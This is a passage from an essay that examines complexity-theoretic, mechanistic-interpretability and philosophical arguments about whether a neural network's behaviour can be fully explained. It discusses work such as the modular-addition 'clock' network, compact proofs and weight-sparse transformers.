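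Measurement can't settle the question either. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every input, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is some level of complexity that no particular object can be proved to exceed. Researchers can show that a network is simple by finding a short description of it, but if they don't find one, they generally can't prove that none exists.

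The counting argument shows that no method can produce a shorter exact explanation for every possible system. Yampolskiy draws the stronger conclusion that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle. This requires the further premise that such systems' decisions are more like random strings than like a simple rule such as "are most of the bits on?".

He proposes to compress the model together with its input data, but a particular decision may also depend on very little of either. If the loan system automatically refuses everyone under 18, "she is 17" fully explains one refusal, however complicated the system's treatment of adults may be.

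### The limits of human intelligence

Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility largely by comparing people with one another. Universities test applicants because some courses require a certain level of ability, and parents who explain to a five-year-old where babies come from leave out DNA. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as wide, and he predicts that people would be unable to understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure how difficult a concept is. He also points out that people hold about seven items in short-term memory. In the interview he accepted that pen, paper and computers extend what a person can handle, but he thought a large difference would remain.

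A related argument is that a human mind has only finitely many possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. This would be right if understanding something meant holding every one of its states in one's head. But a person who has learned to add in columns understands a procedure that works on numbers of any length, even though no one has pictured every sum.

In his most ambitious argument, Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that a decision was correct. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some proofs are too long for anyone to check, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given set of axioms. Yampolskiy argues that if decisions correspond to such statements, some decisions have no explanation. He adds that a decision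 and its corresponding statement need not be about the same thing.

This confuses explaining a decision with justifying it. If a chess program sacrifices its queen because its network gives the resulting position a high score, that score explains the move, even if the sacrifice does not win by force and no one ever proves it good. Every decision a computer reaches also has a finite record of the steps behind it, which shows that the program produces this output on this input. Gödel's theorem therefore does not imply that any decision lacks causes an investigator could list. The list may be far too long to read, but that is the earlier argument about length.

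### Rao's trade-off between simplicity and error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats length more carefully by asking how much error a simple explanation must contain. Rao models an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates *f*. An explanation counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below a threshold representing how much a person can take in.

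By his complexity gap theorem, any explanation *g* that is simpler than the system *f* by more than a fixed constant must give a different output from *f* on at least one input. The theorem is true almost by definition, because if *g* always gave the same output as *f*, the shortest program for *g* would also be a program for *f*, and *f* could not be more complex than *g*. A perfect explanation therefore needs exactly as many bits as the shortest program for the system.

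The theorem shows that a simpler explanation must differ from the system somewhere, but not how often or by how much. Suppose a system answers "are most of the bits on?" correctly for all but one arbitrary input out of 1,024. An exact description has to identify the exception, which takes about 10 more bits. Without those bits, the simple rule is still right for 99.9% of inputs. Rao's general lower bound on the unavoidable error is only the smallest possible change to a single output. The exception might be an input that nobody will ever type, but it might also be a password that someone has planted in the system, so the theorem gives no reason to ignore it.

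The error can be large if the system is random. Rao's proof shows that for a random yes/no function with a large table, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Any explanation short enough to count as a summary is therefore very inaccurate. Rao claims the same error for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table, but this is too strong. An explanation could copy 60% of the table and guess the rest, and since about half of the guesses would be wrong, its error would be roughly 20%.

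He also compares local with global explanations. A global explanation also works near any particular input, so the best local explanation is at least as good as the best global one of the same complexity. For functions that change smoothly, he estimates how much simpler a local explanation can be. One way to describe such a function is to divide the range of each input variable into small intervals and give one output for each box this creates. With ten intervals per variable, two variables make 100 boxes and ten make 10 billion. This exponential growth is only an upper limit on what a global explanation needs, since a constant function meets the same smoothness condition and takes one line to describe.

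Rao claims that the required length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood. His proof works where the neighbourhood is so small that one constant answer is accurate enough. In larger neighbourhoods, his program looks up a separate answer for each of many smaller regions, and he does not count the bits needed to store those answers. The case he proves gives an explanation like "for applicants almost identical to this one, the score is about −1.9", which is accurate but would not help an applicant who wants to know why they got that score.

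Rao argues from these results that no system of regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error at once, and that some proposals implicitly demand the impossible. He is right about a rule that demands a short, error-free explanation of every system, however complex. But his conclusion does not follow for a rule that tolerates rare mistakes, because error can be above zero and still be negligible.

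### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

The complexity gap theorem has no force if the system happens to be simple. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to rule this out by starting from the task instead of the system. They argue that these four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The environment is complex, meaning that the right outputs are hard to derive from the inputs.
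- The AI performs well in that environment.
- People can interpret the explanation of the AI.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

They do not try to define interpretability. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, and then show that under the other three conditions it can't be. For a single input *x* and output *y*, their central result is:

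−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

If the computer works with 0s and 1s, every term is a number of bits.

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives output *y* on input *x*, and −log Q(y|x) measures how far the AI was from expecting *y*. If the probability is 1 in 1,024, this term is 10 bits. It is small when the AI performs well.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that a character takes up (7 for plain English text). A completely faithful explanation must allow a fixed program to calculate the probability of every possible output on this input, as precisely as anyone likes.
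- 2 log(L·|e| + 1) is a small correction, which the proof needs in order to mark where the explanation ends.
- C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*.
- The constant *c* is the same for every AI, input and output.

The inequality holds because a faithful explanation can help compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate how likely each output was, and so use a code that gives likely outputs short labels. The label for *y* is then only slightly longer than −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the label together are enough to reconstruct *y*, so they cannot be shorter in total than the shortest program for *y*, apart from the correction and the constant. Averaging over all inputs and outputs in the environment gives the general version. If the average complexity is high and the AI performs well,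 the explanations must be long on average.

Suzuki and Wang show that their argument would fail if they measured the complexity of the environment's whole probability distribution, which is the more obvious choice. A distribution can be extremely complex just because it differs very slightly from a simple one in the probability of two unusual outputs. An AI that ignored this difference would be easy to explain and would perform almost perfectly.

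They acknowledge several limits. The theorem covers only complete faithfulness and gives no bound for nearly faithful explanations. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of an environment like human conversation. They hypothesise that it is complex enough for the theorem to matter, and support this by pointing out that programs could not produce good text until large language models arrived.

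Proponents of this argument conclude that researchers should aim to explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, and that those who govern AI should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

### How long an explanation the inequality demands

The theorem is correct, but it requires much less than this conclusion suggests. A program can produce any reply by containing its text, so a reply's complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant. A 500-word reply in plain English has about 2,800 characters, or 19,600 bits. Even if the reply were impossible to compress and the AI had been almost certain to give it, the inequality would require an explanation of only about 2,800 characters, or one page. Ordinary prose is easy to compress, so the real requirement would be lower.

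It falls further when many replies would be good. If a hundred thousand replies to a question are equally good, even a perfect AI must spread its probability over them, and the performance term grows. Suzuki and Wang discuss this problem. The average uncertainty about the right output, called entropy, is a loss that no AI can avoid. If the complexity of the outputs were no greater than their entropy, the performance term alone would satisfy the inequality, and the inequality would imply nothing about the length of the explanation.

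The paper shows that complexity can be much greater than entropy by constructing an environment in which the right output is always the same long, incompressible string. The output is certain, so the entropy is zero, but the complexity can be as high as one likes. An AI that performs well here does need a long explanation, but one that is easy to understand. It would consist of "it always prints the following" and then the string, which makes it about as long as the output.

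Suzuki and Wang also remark that their result extends to what happens inside the system if the internal activations are counted as part of the output. This raises the ceiling, because a record of every activation is far longer than the reply. But an environment can determine which replies are good without determining which activations are correct, and the only standard for those is the network itself. The inequality then implies that an account from which one could reconstruct every activation must contain enough information to do so, but few people who ask for an explanation want such an account.

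An appendix compares networks with human abilities. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading English day and night at an average speed would take in about 4 billion bits a year, so they would need 14 years to take in that much. The record for memorising digits of pi, 70,000, comes to about 233,000 bits. These figures confirm that nobody can read a printout of the weights. The size of the weights sets an upper limit on how long a faithful explanation needs to be, and the inequality sets a lower limit of about a page for a typical reply, so the shortest faithful explanation could be any length between the two.

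For global explanations, Suzuki and Wang argue only that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the shortest explanation for any single input, give or take a constant. This argument does not show that a global explanation must be longer than the system's longest output.

Treating many questions as a single input gives a stronger bound. A system that had memorised a directory of a million random seven-digit telephone numbers could take the list of names and produce the list of numbers almost without error. The numbers contain about 23 million bits of information, so by the inequality any completely faithful explanation of the system must contain about that much. It would take some 50 hours to read, and no improvement in method could make it much shorter.

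Large language models have also memorised many arbitrary facts, such as dates, names and irregular spellings. A complete explanation of such a model's behaviour would have to include all of these facts, or something from which a reader could derive them. So for systems that have memorised a lot, an understandable explanation very probably must leave something out.

But the telephone system also shows that what the explanation leaves out may not matter much. "It has memorised the directory and looks up the name" omits a million numbers but nothing else of interest. Anyone who needs one of the numbers can look it up, so people can use even the long version without being able to remember it. The arguments from length would be much more troubling if the way a model combines and applies its stored information were as irregular as a telephone directory, but none of the theorems implies that it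 is.

### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Even when a short and faithful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied this problem in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), for systems that answer yes or no based on a list of yes/no features. One task they considered is finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer whatever the other features are. In the loan example, this would be the shortest list of facts about the applicant that was enough for a refusal. Another is finding the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the answer.

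For a single unit that answers yes or no, a computer can answer both questions quickly, essentially by sorting the features by weight. For networks with several layers, both questions belong to classes of problems that no known method always solves quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. A hundred features can form about 10³⁰ sets, and in the worst cases no known method does fundamentally better than searching through an enormous number of them. Even checking whether a proposed set guarantees the answer is hard in this sense, so an investigator could have a correct explanation of a decision and be unable to confirm it.

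Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham reached similar conclusions about circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They found that many versions of the search for the smallest part of a network that accounts for a behaviour are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some less demanding searches are feasible, such as the search for a circuit that accounts for the behaviour but may include unnecessary parts.

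These results describe the worst case. Computers routinely solve large practical instances of problems that are intractable in general, and trained networks may well be easier to analyse than the networks mathematicians construct for their proofs. The results also limit investigators differently from the theorems about length, because a faster computer or a good guess can help with a search but cannot shorten an incompressible description.

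### Describing a network by how it was trained

Under Kolmogorov complexity, any program that produces the network counts as a description of it, including the program that trained it. Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between a short training program and the millions of weights it produces is therefore also a contrast between two descriptions of the same network. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the code, training data and starting values together determine every weight. Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that brains, too, may be easier to understand through the processes that shape them than through their connections, and suggested that neuroscientists should pay more attention to the rules of learning and development.

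A description of how to repeat a large language model's training is not short, because it has to include the training text, which usually takes up far more space than the weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using only the rules of the game. A repeatable version of its training would need no human games as data, so the code, the rules and the starting values would determine millions of weights while taking up much less space than a list of them. The Kolmogorov complexity of such a network is therefore low, however complicated its play may look.

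By Rao's measure, this short program could count as an interpretable explanation with no error. A programmer could read and understand all of it, but could not use it to say why the network prefers one move to another without repeating the training and watching what the network does. The theorems about length don't account for this problem, because they ignore how long a program takes to run and treat shortness as a substitute for comprehensibility. Someone who wants to understand a move has to study the trained network and find out what its weights compute.

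## The case that a network's mechanisms can be recovered in full

Researchers can inspect and rerun a trained network in ways they cannot with a person. Simon, Kunin and colleagues conclude from this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the obstacle to a theory of neural networks is their complexity. Some researchers go further and hope to explain everything a network does, mechanism by mechanism.

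### What the proponents promise

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote that the field had long wanted the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings, and that recent results had given it a real chance of success. He made a more modest forecast, saying he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed to detect "most model problems" by 2027. This forecast could come true even if nobody ever explained a model completely, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain the patient's brain. Amodei also worried that extremely capable systems might arrive before interpretability was ready, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

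Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, aims for full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, he compares it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a faulty program run instead of guessing from what it prints. He also expects that an understanding of why a safety method works will carry over better to future systems. Gao gives no date and concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible". But he thinks researchers can measure their progress, for example by replacing a network's real activations with the ones an explanation predicts and checking whether the network still works. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest such tests devised so far.

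Simon and colleagues promise a theory of training but don't say when it will arrive. They compare it to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure without following each molecule. Their theory would predict, for example, how a network's performance changes with its size, but it "will not and should not aim to describe everything". They leave the mechanisms inside particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they call the biology of deep learning, where their own theory is the physics.

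Of these three statements, only Gao's makes complete explanation the goal, and he is unsure whether anyone can reach it. The better argument for the view comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered.

### A network that adds on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the best-known example, a small transformer trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network had one layer of attention and one layer of 512 ReLU units. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, soon memorised them, and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right. This is grokking, the delayed learning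 that Burda and Edwards had stumbled on.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. Picture a clock face with 113 evenly spaced hours, each about 3.19 degrees from the next. To add 100 and 50, the network takes these steps:

1. It places each number on the clock. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle: (0.750, −0.662) for 100 and (−0.935, 0.354) for 50.
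2. It combines the two points into the point for their sum. Adding the coordinates would not add the angles, so the network in effect uses two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the two angles:

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

   The result is (−0.468, 0.884), a point at 117.9 degrees. The angles add up to 477.9 degrees, but a full turn leads back to the same place, so the network gets the remainder without having to subtract anything.
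3. It compares this point with the position z of every possible answer, using a third identity:

   cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) · cos z + sin(x + y) · sin z

The result is 1 if the two positions coincide and lower otherwise. The number 37 is at 117.9 degrees, so it scores 1, which matches the remainder when 113 is subtracted from 150.

On this clock, however, 38 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 37. The network gets around this by adding up the scores from five clocks, on which going up by one moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours. The clock with 14-hour steps gives 38 a score of only 0.71, but it gives 45 nearly the same score as 37, because eight steps of 14 hours fall one hour short of a full turn. The clock with 35-hour steps gives 45 a score of −0.99. If the five counted equally, 37 would get 5 points, 45 about 1.4 and 38 about −2. Since 113 is prime, only the right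 answer can score 1 on any of the clocks.

### How well the account matches the network

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation based on sines and cosines, because an appealing explanation can be false, as one for the XOR network was. They first checked the weights that lead from the 512 units to the answers. If their explanation is right, these weights should consist almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies. After they subtracted those waves, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the original size. The activations that these weights pick out also matched the formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which accounted for 93% to 98% of their variation.

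The researchers then replaced the activations of 433 of the units with simple formulas built from sines and cosines. The network's accuracy stayed the same, and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3%. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

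That last result is good evidence that the network uses the clocks to produce its answers, but it also shows that the explanation is not exact. If the network did only what the explanation describes, removing everything else would have changed nothing. The formula with five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and the unexplained remainder makes the network slightly less confident in correct answers. This remainder hardly matters for predicting which answer the network gives, but a complete account of every number it computes would have to explain it.

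The explanation also helped to show that the grokking was gradual, though it had looked like a sudden discovery from outside. The researchers went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the clocks, while its performance on new pairs stayed poor. It then shed the memorised answers, because training also penalised large weights and the clocks needed smaller ones. Its performance on new pairs jumped during this clean-up, after the clocks had been built.

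### The layer that stayed opaque

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the layer of ReLU units and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. The identities require multiplication, which a ReLU unit cannot do directly. Later researchers described the layer of a similar network by running every possible input through it, which explains the layer no better than writing down the four rows of the XOR table explains XOR.

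*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained the ReLU layer in a network closely related to Nanda's. This network worked with remainders after division by 59, and its simplified attention layer only averaged the two points. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle of that direction. If the halfway direction is at 50 degrees, for example, the answer is at 100 degrees.

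Each unit responds most strongly when the halfway direction is close to the unit's preferred angle, and not at all when it is more than 90 degrees away. The unit pushes the output towards twice its preferred angle. When the halfway direction is 50 degrees, the units that prefer angles near 50 are the most active, and they push towards 100. The preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the pushes in other directions roughly cancel out. Yip and colleagues recognised this as a standard way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle.

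They also found that the units carry a second, fainter wave at twice their main frequency, which earlier work on these networks had missed. When the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal. The second wave strengthens the right answer in these cases.

In the network they studied most closely, the sum of rectangles differed from the true area by 3% to 5%. But the tightest limit on the error that they could prove from the weights, without trying every input, was 48% to 70%. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and these faults partly cancel out in a way the researchers could not efficiently calculate. They knew what the layer does and roughly how, but could not fully explain why it is so accurate.

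### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The gap between measured and proven error comes from a method that several of the same researchers had developed earlier that year. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing an explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works, but this takes a long time. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to take shortcuts, so a good explanation should allow a short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

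They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks work simply. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest of the four gets most of the attention, and then they copy whatever they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 different proof strategies, of which three show the pattern:

| Basis of the proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
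|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Splitting the network into parts and trying every case for each part | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Using more of the explanation of how each part works | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The last column measures how much the explanation leaves undetermined, since the proof must allow for anything the unexplained parts could do. Understanding the network made the proofs millions of times shorter. Proofs based on more faithful explanations guaranteed more correct answers, while some crude short proofs guaranteed only about three in a million.

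The networks are 99.92% accurate regardless of the proof, so the lower guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation. Gross and colleagues blame these gaps on "compounding structureless errors", small leftover effects with no known pattern. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 10 points, and 20 leftover effects can each shift the lead by 1 point in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and a typical total shift is 4 or 5 points. But a proof has to allow for all 20 reducing the lead, which would reverse the answer. This problem gets worse as the number of parts in a network grows.

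*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they can score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, however the investigator arrived at it. But proof is a demanding test. An engineer who understands a bridge well may still be unable to prove that it will stand, and a weak guarantee likewise does not show that an explanation is wrong.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

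The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on arguments that are less strict than proofs. These arguments treat the leftover effects as unrelated unless someone points out a connection, so in the example the predicted shift would be 4 or 5 points. They go wrong if there is a connection that nobody has noticed. ARC therefore has to ask whether a network could do something striking for no reason that anyone could point out.

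The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025 Eric Neyman of ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns random logic circuits that scramble a string of bits reversibly. If a circuit scrambles 30 bits, about a million of its inputs end in ten zeros, and each of these has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. One would expect about a thousand such cases, so a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence.

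The conjecture holds that a fast program exists that can check a proposed explanation of a circuit. Every circuit with the strange property would have an explanation of manageable length that passes the check, while for at least 99% of random circuits, no explanation would pass. An explanation only has to point to structure that random circuits almost never have, not prove that the circuit has the property.

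ARC published the conjecture without a proof. Refuting it outright would be very hard, because a refutation would show that some true statements of the form "no input does this" have no short proof. That would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. The lack of a refutation is therefore only weak evidence that the conjecture is true.

Even a proof of the conjecture would give Gao only part of what he wants. The conjecture covers one property of one family of circuits, and extending it to trained networks would take further work. The explanations it requires must be quick for a computer to check, but they may still be far too long for a person to follow. It also applies only to striking regularities. If a network has memorised a telephone directory, there is nothing striking about its giving a particular number, so the conjecture does not imply that this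 output has an explanation shorter than the entry itself.

### Networks trained to be easier to understand

Researchers can train networks to be easier to explain, rather than work with whatever ordinary training produces. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that write Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to 0, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

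To compare these models with ordinary, dense ones, the researchers devised 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model in place badly damaged performance, so the model depended on that circuit.

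The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, and a reader can check every step of how it works. One unit detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. When the quotation is due to close, an attention head finds where the first unit was active and copies the value of the second, so the network produces the matching mark.

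Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It measures the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to leave out the outer closing bracket. When they tested this, the complete model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown failure is a harder test than reproducing known behaviour, and I would not expect a merely plausible explanation to pass it.

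At a fixed size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. According to Gao's essay, units and connections picked at random from these models are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits.

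*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models were individually understandable. This partly addresses the worry that the readable circuits were unrepresentative. The same procedure found a far smaller fraction in ordinary dense models, which confirms that the result depends heavily on the sparse training.

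Gao and colleagues have a possible way to explain ordinary dense models. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's, so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. Their results are preliminary, and an explanation obtained this way is only as faithful as the translation.

### From small networks to the most capable ones

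Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most research in the field addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. The complete or nearly complete successes come from networks with one narrow task. Nanda and colleagues could test their account on all 12,769 input pairs, and the network used trigonometry they already knew. Nobody can list all the texts that a chatbot might receive, and it may process them in ways that no textbook describes.

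How hard a network is to explain depends on more than its size. The clock network has more than 200,000 weights, yet its method can be described on one page. *AlgZoo*, a post on the forum LessWrong from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 weights that remained uninterpreted. The clock network was easier than its size suggests because nearly all of its weights serve one regular procedure. A large language model does many different things with the same weights, and Amodei expects it to contain millions of circuits that interact in complex ways. If one person needed a working day to explain each circuit, a million circuits would take about 4,000 years, so any complete account would have to rely on automation. Nanda and colleagues said much the same about their own method, which took a lot of manual effort.

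Recovering a network's mechanisms would be easier if different networks learned the same circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call this the universality hypothesis and think that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed if it were false. That seems too strong, because researchers could still study each important model separately, at greater expense. The evidence from small networks is mixed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different circuits for the same addition task when they changed the training settings, but argues that the networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level.

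Proponents can reply that a mechanism often looks like a mess until someone finds the right way to analyse it. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that have learned multiplication with remainders turn it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. It also shows that their method had seemed less interpretable because researchers were using the tools that had worked for addition, which revealed waves at every frequency and no clear pattern.

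For instance, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. The remainder is 2 for 3² and 6 for 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. When the researchers sorted the numbers by their exponents, they found the same clean clocks as in addition. A better analysis might also explain what is still unexplained in a larger model. But mathematicians had known the right order for centuries in this case, and nobody has a comparable guide to what a language model does with a legal question.

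AI systems absorb more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, but Gao might accept an explanation that lets a person answer any particular question about the system, given enough time. A commenter on Gao's essay objected that a perfect answer to even one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the system that would make the answer wrong. Better tools would not remove this problem. Arguments that fall short of certainty also face practical difficulties. When investigators disable one part of a language model, other parts may partly take over its work, and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model favours. Removing one part can therefore make it look less important than it is.

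This objection undermines certainty more than understanding. The clock explanation left 5% of the variation in the output scores unexplained, but Nanda and colleagues still learned from it how the network adds and why it seemed to learn so suddenly. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to expect that researchers will recover many more mechanisms, including some in the largest models. The claim that they could recover all of them is an extrapolation from networks that were small, specially trained or devoted to one task.

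Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a correct mechanistic explanation for every small region of the possible inputs and still have no explanation that covers them all. The XOR network is a small example, with one rule for sums below 1 and another for sums above 1, but both rules fit into one sentence. A language model could have so many regions that a person could read about only some of them.

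## The view that every explanation selects, and that selection can be enough

Many philosophers would say that every explanation is incomplete. They would therefore see nothing unusual in being able to read about only some of a model's regions, though this sounds like failure to anyone who hopes for a complete explanation. David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) gives the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had causes of its own, such as the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless. The crash also depended on the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Because the process was continuous, any list of its stages leaves out others in between.

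Lewis called all of this the causal history of the crash. He argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. He wrote that the answers people give to such questions are "all partial, but some are more partial than others." The whole explanation would be the whole truth about that history, which he thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or pass on.

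The information need not name a cause. If someone explains that a CIA man was in the room by coincidence when an official dropped dead, the listener learns that there was no plot. Saying that a bank's program did not use an applicant's age would be explanatory in the same way. People can also know what kind of process is occurring without knowing its details. Lewis observed that the exact laws of storms are presumably too complicated to discover, yet meteorologists know a great deal about what commonly happens inside storms.

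Lewis thought that some true but partial explanations were better than others. An explanation may contain too little, repeat what people already know, address the wrong question, or give them more than they can handle, as a printout of a model's weights does. Still, he held that, other things being equal, an explanation is better when it gives more correct information. He therefore saw incompleteness as a real shortcoming, though one that every explanation shares.

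A computer can record every step from a network's input to its output, so investigators have this part of the causal history in full. They still have to select from it because they can't take it all in, whereas investigators of a car crash also lack most of the facts.

### Why this rather than that?

If every explanation selects among causes, something has to determine which ones it includes. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, used the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store enough food may explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Both causes are real, but which one belongs in the explanation depends on the alternative with which the question compares the famine. Philosophers call this alternative the foil, and this kind of explanation contrastive.

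Lewis also argued that a good answer to a contrastive question cites a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford.

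Lipton showed that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The invitation from Monash would still meet the condition, because it would still have been a cause of his going there and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton proposed looking for an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause in one that has no counterpart in the other, as a controlled experiment does. He admitted that two cases seldom differ in only one respect, and he left open what to say when they differ in several. The problem is worse in a language model, where changing one word of the prompt may alter a large share of the activations.

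In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) made explanation depend even more on the question. In his story, a French nobleman explains to a guest that the shadow on his terrace is long because the tower beside it is tall. A maid later tells the guest that the nobleman built the tower that tall because he had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace every evening. Whether the height explains the shadow or the other way round depends on the conversation.

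Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. AcaWiki's summary of his theory, *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, defines such a question by the fact to explain, the alternatives to it, and what counts as relevant. He also distinguishes partial from complete answers. If someone asks whether one can reach Victoria both by ferry and by plane, "you can get there by ferry" is a partial answer and "yes, by both" is a complete one. The complete answer omits the timetable, the fares and nearly everything else about the journey, because the question can be answered without them. By this standard, a critic who calls an explanation incomplete needs to name the question it fails to answer.

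Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, under this theory, anything could explain anything. If the questioner alone decides what is relevant, someone who believes in astrology can ask for an explanation in terms of the planets and get one. They argued that van Fraassen could avoid this only by accepting that good explanations have some objective merit beyond fitting the observations. He had denied that they do in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same book, where he wrote that the word "explains" is "radically context-dependent".

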